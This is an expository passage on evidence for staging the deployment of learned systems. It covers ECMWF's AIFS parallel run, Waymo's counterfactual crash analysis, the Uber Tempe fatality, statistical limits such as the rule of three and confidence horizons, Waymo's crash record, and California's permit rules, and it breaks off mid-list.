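The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tested a learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), by running it alongside its established model. The established model calculates the weather from the laws of physics, while AIFS learned from decades of past weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIFS ran four times a day from October 2023 until it became operational on 25 February 2025, a parallel run of about 16 months. ECMWF published the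 AIFS forecasts throughout and could not stop anyone from acting on them, so this was not shadow mode in the strict sense. But anyone who consulted them could also consult the established forecast.

In *AIFS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts made during the live run with direct observations and with ECMWF's "analyses", its best reconstructions of the atmosphere at a given time. The comparisons covered the upper air, surface weather and tropical cyclone tracks. Moldovan and colleagues report that the version prepared for operation led the physics-based model by 12 to 24 hours in the medium range. With a 24-hour lead, a six-day AIFS forecast is about as good as a five-day forecast from the physics-based model. They obtained these scores by running the new version on the weather of 2023, which was not in its training data, so the case for launch combined live running with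 tests on past weather.

ECMWF also knew of weaknesses in AIFS Single when it launched the model. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) states that the model "still struggles to represent small-scale extreme events". It predicted rainfall above 10 mm a day too rarely. Its grid points were 28 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model (ECMWF launch announcement, 2025). ECMWF's public list of faults, *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, adds that the model predicts the paths of cyclones well but underestimates their strongest winds.

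These weaknesses arise because the model was trained to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, and the model's inputs make each equally likely. A forecast of 20 mm for one town and none for the other is right half the time and off by 20 mm in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 mm for each town is always off by 10 mm, so its average squared error is only 100. The second forecast scores better, yet it never predicts heavy rain. A parallel run is misleading when its overall score is good but its results in the dangerous cases are poor, and a developer can detect this only by scoring those cases separately.

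ECMWF discovered another fault only after the launch. At certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens, the operational model kept predicting rain in fine weather, usually 1 or 2 mm a day but sometimes as much as 25 mm. ECMWF traced this to soil moisture, which had too much weight in the training. The months-long parallel run was still worthwhile, but it could not have revealed this fault because it tested an earlier model that did not include soil moisture and that ECMWF replaced on launch day. ECMWF fixed the fault in a version introduced on 31 July 2025.

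ECMWF kept its physics-based model running after it launched the AI model, which limited the damage a fault in the new model could do. A forecaster who saw rain over the Fens in one forecast and none in the other had a reason to investigate. Few robotaxi companies could offer a similar check, because only one driver can steer a car at a time.

### Supervised driving and the question "what if?"

The software's decisions first have real consequences when staff supervise a car on public roads. Other drivers react to the car, its sensors have to work in real rain, and staff see whether it can complete a journey. But the safety driver affects the results. If she brakes just before a collision, the log contains no collision, and the developer still needs to know whether one would have happened without her.

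Engineers answer this with counterfactual simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo does it:

1. The engineers take the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration from just before the driver took over, together with the sensor recordings.
2. They run the driving software from that moment and simulate what the car would have done over the next few seconds.
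3. They check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
4. If so, they replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how a human would have reacted to the simulated car.
5. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

The fourth step is necessary because the recording shows how people reacted to the safety driver. For example, Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is going to stay on the pavement, takes over and speeds up again, so the motorist behind doesn't need to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded motorist would drive into it, although a real motorist would probably have braked.

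How quickly that motorist brakes can decide the outcome. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 20 metres apart, when the front car brakes to a stop at 5 metres per second squared and the driver behind brakes at 6. If he reacts after 1.5 seconds, he stops with about a metre to spare. If he takes 2 seconds, he hits the front car at about 19 mph. Waymo based its published figures on models that give a single response to each situation. A single response is easier to explain than a range, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on reaction time. A result that reverses when the reaction time changes by half a second should count as uncertain.

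The published figures cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with trained operators in 2019, plus 65,000 miles without operators up to September 2020. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise, and more than 99.9% of these simulations showed no contact. Some of the cars were already carrying passengers, but the method works equally well with an empty car. There were 47 contacts of any kind, 20 real and 27 only in simulation. Two of the real ones would have been worse if the operator had not stepped in, so Waymo counts them as simulated and reports 18 real and 29 simulated contacts.

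| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Severe enough to set off an airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Another vehicle reverses into the car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle turning or crossing | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** | **8** |

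Counting only the actual contacts, without the simulated ones, would give a rate of about three per million miles instead of nearly eight. It would also make rear-end collisions seem to be almost the whole problem and angled ones seem rare, because operators were preventing angled collisions by braking or steering but could do little about a driver who ran into them from behind. Five of the eight most severe contacts were also simulated. None of the 47 contacts was in the two highest severity classes.

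Schwall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the contacts, including the eight most severe, to mistakes by other people. This is fair under the rules of the road, but it may slightly understate the software's role. In four of the simulated collisions, another driver tried to pass the Waymo car on the right while it was slowing down to turn right. Because this mistake recurred, the way the car approaches its turns may have contributed.

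Waymo simulated each event with the software that was in the car on the day rather than its latest version. This strengthens the results, because the engineers had already learned from the 2019 events and the latest version would have had an unfair advantage. The estimate still depends on Waymo's own unpublished models of human behaviour, and the best check is to compare it with later driving without operators. The combined rate predicts about half a contact in the 65,000 miles driven that way, and there was one. That is consistent with the estimate, but 65,000 miles is too few for a strong test.

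In supervised driving, a drop in the number of operator takeovers can be a warning sign that is easy to mistake for progress, because operators should take over less often as the software improves but will also do so if they stop paying attention.

### The fatal test in Tempe

One of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

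| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Sometimes stationary, sometimes moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
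| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | None recorded | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It either treated her as stationary or assumed that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

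Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator to the delay. After the second had passed, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. Ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force, the hardest braking the software allowed would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to less than 20.

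This design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, slightly before the radar's first detection, and looked up again about one second before it. During the trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

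Uber had also removed protections that might have caught the error. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system may have avoided her less often, but it was a working safety device that Uber had not fully replaced.

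The NTSB's chairman, quoted in ISHN, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". The company's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of the tests. Managers said they checked videos of operators at random, but they could not document how often. The operator had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance award in the last quarter of 2017.

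After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. But engineers who have studied a case can nearly always make the software pass it, so Uber's result is weak evidence of how the car would respond to a pedestrian in another situation it was not designed for.

### A safety case for the test itself

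Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The car was as dangerous to her as it would have been with a passenger in the back. A developer who thinks of safety as something to prove before customers arrive could easily put off the hard questions until then. Testing on public roads therefore needs its own safety case, which the developer should complete before the first supervised mile.

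As at any supervised stage, much of the safety case concerns the operator, because software under development will fail and something else has to catch the failures. Uber's safety case would have needed claims such as "the operator is watching the road", "the operator has enough warning to act" and "the car brakes if the operator does not". Videos of the operators would have cast doubt on the first claim. The other two were false by design, since the software gave no warning when it began to wait and would not brake hard once a collision was unavoidable. Uber could have found these problems before the crash by writing the claims down and making someone responsible for checking them.

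The NTSB made a similar recommendation to Arizona, that the state require developers to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before permitting any tests. A written case would also have made it harder to remove the second operator without discussion. That change didn't widen the operating limits or add users, so it may not have looked like a new stage. But it halved the number of people watching the road, and it should have required evidence beforehand that one person, alone at night on a familiar loop, would keep watching.

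## How much trouble-free use justifies the next stage

How much a stage without injuries counts in a system's favour depends on the number of uses, whether the next stage will resemble them, and what the developer already had reason to believe about its safety. According to the University of York's *When to stop testing automated driving functions* (2020), "We simply don't know for sure" how much testing a driving system needs before release. Statistics does give a definite answer for the simplest case, though, and it is usually stricter than people expect.

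### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same small probability p of a harmful event, independent of the other uses. The probability that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, which is nearly e^(−np) for small p. The highest plausible p after a clean record is the value at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, this 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% describes the method rather than any particular system. If a system's true rate is over the limit, a developer who always follows the rule will pass it at most one time in 20.

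The gates for the ice-warning app let it miss one icy stretch in ten, or one in 20 at the later stages. Suppose the developers later want to promise cyclists no more than one miss in 1,000 icy crossings. They need 3,000 crossings without a miss, for example from 150 testers who make 20 each. If they allow for one miss, they need about 4,700 crossings, because the probability of at most one miss, e^(−np) × (1 + np), falls to 5% when np, the expected number of misses, is 4.74. If they allow for two, they need about 6,300.

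An app that misses one crossing in 3,000 on average is three times better than promised, but it still has a 63% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the first 3,000 crossings. The developers should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of crossings.

The crossings also have to be independent, which is unlikely with 150 cyclists in one town. If each tester rides over the same bridge 20 times on the same frosty morning, the app will probably be right every time or wrong every time. In the worst case, the 3,000 crossings count as only 150 independent ones, and the upper limit is one miss in 50.

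A small number of trouble-free uses is weak evidence that a system is safe. A medical assistant that has handled 250 cases without a harmful error could still be making one in every 83 cases. Uber's test cars had driven their loop in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. Even if those trips had been independent and alike, that record could not have ruled out a rate of one death per 17,000 trips.

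### Why nobody can prove a low death rate before release

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They found that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more often than the average American driver (recounted in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). The figure follows from the rule of three, since American traffic kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) equates this distance to 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

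Developers cannot prove the cars safe before release, and cost is only one reason. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die during the test, so it would expose the public to as much risk as a commercial launch. Developers also would not leave their software unchanged for 12.5 years, and miles driven with an old version may not be evidence that the new one is safe.

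Other evidence can shorten the test, but not nearly enough. Bishop and his co-authors cite a calculation in which the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the target. The test would still require 69 million miles, and an assessor with good grounds for that much confidence would hardly need it.

Aviation has a more extreme version of this problem. Regulators want design faults to cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion flight hours, and no test programme could show that. Western regulators accept evidence that the developer followed demanding engineering practices instead of asking for statistical proof. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, though it usually applies this to systems backed up by other layers of protection.

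The RAND figure is so large because deaths are rare. A developer can show much sooner that a car doesn't cause more common kinds of harm too often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers in four American urban areas were in 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, about two million miles without an injury crash would show that a car does no worse than that, and a test fleet can drive that far before launch.

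### Confidence for a limited next period

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini ask for less than RAND did. A developer about to add 20 cars for six months needs to know how likely those cars are to get through the six months without a mishap, not the death rate over the whole life of the product. After the six months, it can decide again with more evidence.

Their calculation starts from an unknown probability q that a single use ends in a mishap, and from a distribution f(q) that describes what the assessor believes about q beforehand. If N uses have gone well, the probability R that the next M uses will also go well is

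R = ∫ (1 − q)^(N+M) f(q) dq ÷ ∫ (1 − q)^N f(q) dq

The difficulty is that nobody can justify a whole curve of beliefs about q. The method therefore asks for a single number, the prior probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, so that q is zero. For the remaining 1 − P it assumes whatever would make the prediction worst. The worst fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to show up soon. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past N uses, and k is M divided by N, the risk of a mishap in the next period is

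risk = (1 − P) · x · (1 − x^k) ÷ [P + (1 − P) · x]

with x set to the value that makes the risk largest.

If P = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst x is about 0.70, which means a fault with a 70% chance of having stayed hidden. Before any use, the assessor gave such a fault a probability of 8%. After the clean record, its probability is 0.08 × 0.70 ÷ (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.70), or 5.7%. Over a period five times as long as the past one, it would appear with a probability of 83%, so the risk is 83% of 5.7%, a little under 5%. A prior of about 0.92 therefore supports 95% confidence that the system will get through five times its past use without a mishap. Bishop and colleagues call this period the confidence horizon, and it grows with every clean use.

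| Next use as a multiple of past use (k) | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% | Multiple in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.05 |

The last column matters because a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. With k = 5, past and future use together are six times past use, and the fleet reaches that total in √6, or about 2.45, times the time it has already run. One year of trouble-free operation then supports about 1.45 more years, instead of the five it would support if the fleet stayed the same size.

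A sudden expansion shortens the horizon more sharply. In one of the paper's examples, a fleet of five vehicles has run on a restricted site for 24 months without a mishap. That is 120 vehicle-months, so the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years if the fleet stays at five. If ten new vehicles join every month, the fleet will reach 600 vehicle-months in about ten calendar months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A developer can use the same calculation to choose a growth rate that always leaves enough time to notice trouble and react.

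For test cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues give a more modest example. The assessor is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no mishap during testing, which gives k = 3. If one car drives for a month without a mishap, that justifies three cars for the second month, and if they have no mishap either, nine for the third. After a third month without a mishap, the fleet has driven 13 vehicle-months, which justifies 39 more, so the nine cars can drive for another 4.3 months.

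### What the prior has to carry

The method makes explicit that most of the confidence comes from the prior. In the worked example, the clean record raised confidence from 92% to 95%. In the table, raising k from 10 to 100 raises the required prior from 0.93 to 0.95, so the assessor must already be 95% confident before the first use. An assessor who starts at 50% may add only a fifth as much use as there has already been. A team could therefore justify nearly any expansion by choosing a high enough prior, so it should have to fix that number, with reasons, before the stage begins.

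High prior confidence in a system has been badly wrong before, even on expensive and careful projects. Bishop and his co-authors recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

For a learned system, a 92% chance of having no dangerous fault is not believable. The paper concedes this for self-driving cars in ordinary traffic. It suggests that a simple separate monitor, which brakes when a fixed obstacle comes too close, might justify such a prior in a mine or a factory, where the dangers are few and well understood. Elsewhere the assessor can claim only that the mishap rate is probably below some small bound. The formula still works approximately as long as the bound multiplied by the planned use is negligible. In the test-car example, 100 vehicle-months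 at 10,000 kilometres each would add a risk of 1%, which is small compared with the 10% that the assessor accepts. Over a longer period, the bound determines most of the predicted risk. An assessor who started with a bound of one in 1,000 would still have to predict one mishap in 1,000 uses after a billion uses without a mishap, unless other evidence had lowered the bound.

A single mishap also ends the calculation, since a system without faults cannot have one. This is reasonable early on, because if the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very bad sign. Later it becomes too harsh, because a car that exactly meets the target still has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first ten million kilometres. The method therefore suits the first stages best. It does not work well in the middle period, when there have been some mishaps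 but too few to give a stable rate.

Past uses support a prediction only if the next ones come from the same mix of conditions. A trouble-free summer is therefore poor evidence about winter, and one test car can't sample every district that the later fleet will serve. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) allows for an assessor who doubts that outcomes are independent. As trouble-free uses accumulate, the confidence that the method can guarantee rises for a while and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures could come from a good system or from a mediocre one in a long spell of easy conditions. The less the assessor doubts independence, the later the decline begins. This is a worst case rather than a forecast. A developer can guard against it without adding test uses by spreading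 them over more places and seasons.

### Evidence from before an update

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but developers of learned systems change theirs constantly. Treating every update as a new product would discard nearly all the evidence, while counting all the earlier evidence assumes that no update makes anything worse. Bishop and colleagues would count the old record in full when a change can only have helped, which errs on the cautious side. But the developer has to show that the change did no harm, which is hard with a retrained model. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

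Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for something between the two extremes. In their example, a car has driven in one city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 10,000. The assessor needs to establish a weaker claim, that the car fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000.

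After 200 summer situations without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84%. If the car has also handled 1,000 winter situations without a failure, the figure is about 90%. The winter situations raise confidence as much as roughly 120 more summer ones would, or about one summer situation for every eight winter ones. More winter driving would add hardly anything, because it can't reduce the assessor's 10% doubt about whether summer is as safe.

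The exchange rate holds only for these invented inputs. The method also assumes that the car's software stays fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. So it would help the ice-warning app move to a milder town, but Nuro and Lucid could not have used it to work out how much their supervised miles counted after they upgraded the cars. Until somebody extends the method, a developer who has changed the software would do well to repeat the closed tests, limit exposure for a while and count the old record only in part. Saturation probably still applies after an update, so past a certain point, more evidence about the old version can't settle doubts about how the new one differs.

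### Recording what kind of failure occurred

A developer can also lose evidence by recording too little. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should step in and brake. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not how. This missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can matter a great deal.

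One analysis calculates how much more failure-free operation a monitor needs after a failure before the assessor's confidence returns to 95%. In one case, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 1,000 times as much as one who doesn't. In another, no amount is enough for the assessor who knows. This can happen because the assessor's confidence may have rested on the assumption that a good monitor almost never makes one of the two types of error. If that error then occurs, the monitor probably isn't good. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can't draw that conclusion and regains confidence too quickly.

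These examples involve up to trillions of decisions, far more than a warning app will record. The ice-warning app should still log missed ice and false warnings separately from the first day, because nobody will be able to sort them reliably afterwards.

### Leading indicators

If harm is too rare to count, a developer can track leading indicators such as near misses, which may shorten a test considerably. Suppose cyclists fall once for every 50 skids that a phone's motion sensor records. To show directly that falls occur in fewer than one icy crossing in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 crossings without a fall. The equivalent limit for skids is one in 200 crossings, which 600 crossings without a skid would establish.

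The saving is real only if the ratio of 50 skids to one fall holds for the people and version in question. If the ratio came from staff who are practised riders, and beginners fall in one skid out of ten, the true rate of falls could be five times what the developers think.

Data on robotaxis show how much such ratios vary. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read 736 reports of minor and major contacts that companies had sent to the federal government. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police for 18% of the contacts reported by Waymo and 35% of those reported by Cruise, a competitor that has since closed. Applying Waymo's ratio to Cruise's contacts would therefore have given about half the true number of crashes that warranted a police call. Part of the gap may reflect differences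 in where the two companies drove and what they reported, but such differences also make minor contacts a less reliable indicator of crashes.

Estimating serious harm from more common events can also understate how safe a system is. In the same study, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all severities than human drivers, but 81% fewer crashes with injuries. A leading indicator is most useful as a warning. If skids double after an update, the developers should stop and investigate, even if they don't know the exact ratio of skids to crashes. When the indicator is used to show that a system is safe enough for the next stage, it is only as reliable as the evidence for that ratio.

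### Checking until the result looks good

A developer can spoil any of these tests by watching the results and stopping when they look good. Suppose a version of the ice-warning app misses one crossing in 1,000, exactly at the limit. The chance that its first 3,000 crossings are all clean is 5%, as intended. But if the developers restart the count after every miss and stop once they have 3,000 clean crossings in a row, they have about a 37% chance of succeeding within 10,000 crossings. If they never give up, they are certain to succeed eventually, after about 19,000 crossings on average.

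Few teams would do this openly, but many would fix a bug after each failure, declare a new version and restart the count, which has the same effect if the fixes don't work.

The figure of 4,700 crossings with one miss has a smaller version of this problem. It is correct for a team that planned 4,700 crossings from the start. A team that planned 3,000, saw a miss and then extended the trial has given the app two chances to pass, so an app at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The team can avoid this by planning both chances in advance and making each stricter. If the app must complete about 3,700 clean crossings, 700 more than with a single chance, or 5,600 with one miss, the total chance of passing a bad app stays below 5%.

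For safety, the team should review harmful events every day and stop the trial early if they are serious, because repeated checks are a problem only when one of them can move the application to the next stage.

### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo has now driven enough miles without a human driver to measure some aspects of safety that no one could have proved before its launch. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas.

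| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Fewer crashes than expected | Reduction, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 | 82% (79–85%) |

The intervals come from the crash counts that these rates imply and exclude uncertainty in the human figures. The serious-injury interval is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes. The last figure in the fourth column is a number of crashes, not people, although it appears as 841 injuries in the headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

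The Waymo crashes come from reports that federal rules require the company to file, and the human ones come from police records. Waymo makes three main adjustments to the human data. It removes motorways, because its cars have driven too little on them. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. For both Waymo and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two drivers whose miles are in the total. Counting crashes instead would make the robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

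The estimate has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers had found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. At 38 times that mileage, they find 82% fewer.

Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because there were none in either city. In Los Angeles, the cars drove 67.1 million miles without such a crash, so by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that their rate is at most 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they have driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Drivers no better than the Atlanta average would have had a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious-injury crash.

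Waymo chose the method and did the calculations itself, though it publishes the data so that others can repeat them. The best independent check is the study that TechSpot reported, by Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and leaves out Waymo's adjustments for location and unreported crashes. To make Waymo's crashes comparable with those of human drivers, the researchers kept only the ones that a person would probably have reported, including doubtful cases, which left 64. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its injury crash rate was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32).

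The two studies agree on the direction and rough size of the effect, but they disagree widely about how often human drivers have injury crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles and IIHS puts it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably arises because Waymo weights the figure towards the busy streets its cars use, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend heavily on a model. Even with the lower benchmark, IIHS found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds.

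One criticism of the comparison is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by the same 82%. This answers most of that criticism. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. The results therefore apply within Waymo's operating limits. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as calling the cars safer "on a limited scale".

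The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. No one can calculate the crash rate of such drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims allow a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, bodily injury claims against Waymo were 92% below those against drivers in general and 90% below those against drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, so newer cars account for little of the difference. The claims study was a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the one by IIHS.

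Waymo pools the results of all its software versions, which is the most important limitation for someone who has to approve the next update. The record shows that the versions were good on average, with more weight on the recent ones because they drove more, but it doesn't show whether the next one will be. In the first half of 2026 the fleet drove roughly four million miles a week, which at the average rate means a serious-injury crash about every five months. If an update tripled the rate, there would be one about every eight weeks, and it could take most of a year to be sure that something had changed. Waymo describes the comparison as a check after the fact, not as grounds for approving a release.

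Waymo's total has almost reached the 275 million miles of the RAND calculation, nearly six years after the company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has too few miles. Judging by the IIHS figures, a fleet with the human rate on such roads would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over that distance, regardless of fault. Waymo could demonstrate an improvement with 95% confidence only if it had had at most one.

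## Getting permission for each stage

A developer uses its own gates to decide when it wants to move to the next stage. For some products, it also needs permission from a public authority, which may issue a separate permit for each stage. California does this for driverless vehicles through two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines and other charter services, decides whether a company may carry members of the public in the vehicle and charge them.

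### The DMV's three permits

California's DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which a company needs before it can charge for rides. Until this year, the DMV relied largely on the developer's own certification when granting the deployment permit. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) lists what a manufacturer had to certify, including that it had tested the vehicle and was "satisfied the vehicle is safe for deployment on public roads". California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* also required proof, before any testing, that the manufacturer could pay five million dollars in damages. An insurer that could lose that money has a reason to examine the risk, but the DMV also accepted self-insurance, so a rich company could test without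 an insurer.

California's DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. Under the rules, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and prepare a safety case. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the DMV planned to phase in the rest over the following months.

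Fifty thousand miles is too short a distance to show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, driving that far without an injury crash would show only that a car has fewer than 60 such crashes per million miles, about 40 times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found in four urban areas. A car with ten times that human rate would still have a 47% chance of covering the distance without injuring anyone. Waymo's whole fleet drove that far about every two hours in the first half of 2026. The requirement does stop a developer from skipping a stage, and it gives the DMV some data to look at.

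The data a company reports from its tests may be more useful than the distance it drives. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company applying to expand its driverless testing must report the past year's crashes, hard braking events and system failures. The DMV used to collect "disengagements", meaning every time the software stopped driving, but these included routine and precautionary takeovers. It now counts only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. This removes an incentive for companies to lower their count by telling safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in. The new definition may also miss problems with deliberate design choices, such as the one-second braking delay in Uber's software, because a company could argue that software working as designed has not malfunctioned.

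Trucks may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles outside California, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The operating limits for those miles must have been the same as the planned ones or "comparable", which the DMV judges by road type, speed, climate, signs and lane markings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to calculate how much old evidence is worth in a new setting. The DMV will instead use its judgement, and will count a mile on a comparable Texas road as a full mile.

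### What the DMV sees of a safety case

The DMV does not receive the whole safety case. With an application for driverless testing, the manufacturer submits a "comprehensive description" of it, which has to say how the evidence supports the case in five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when parts fail
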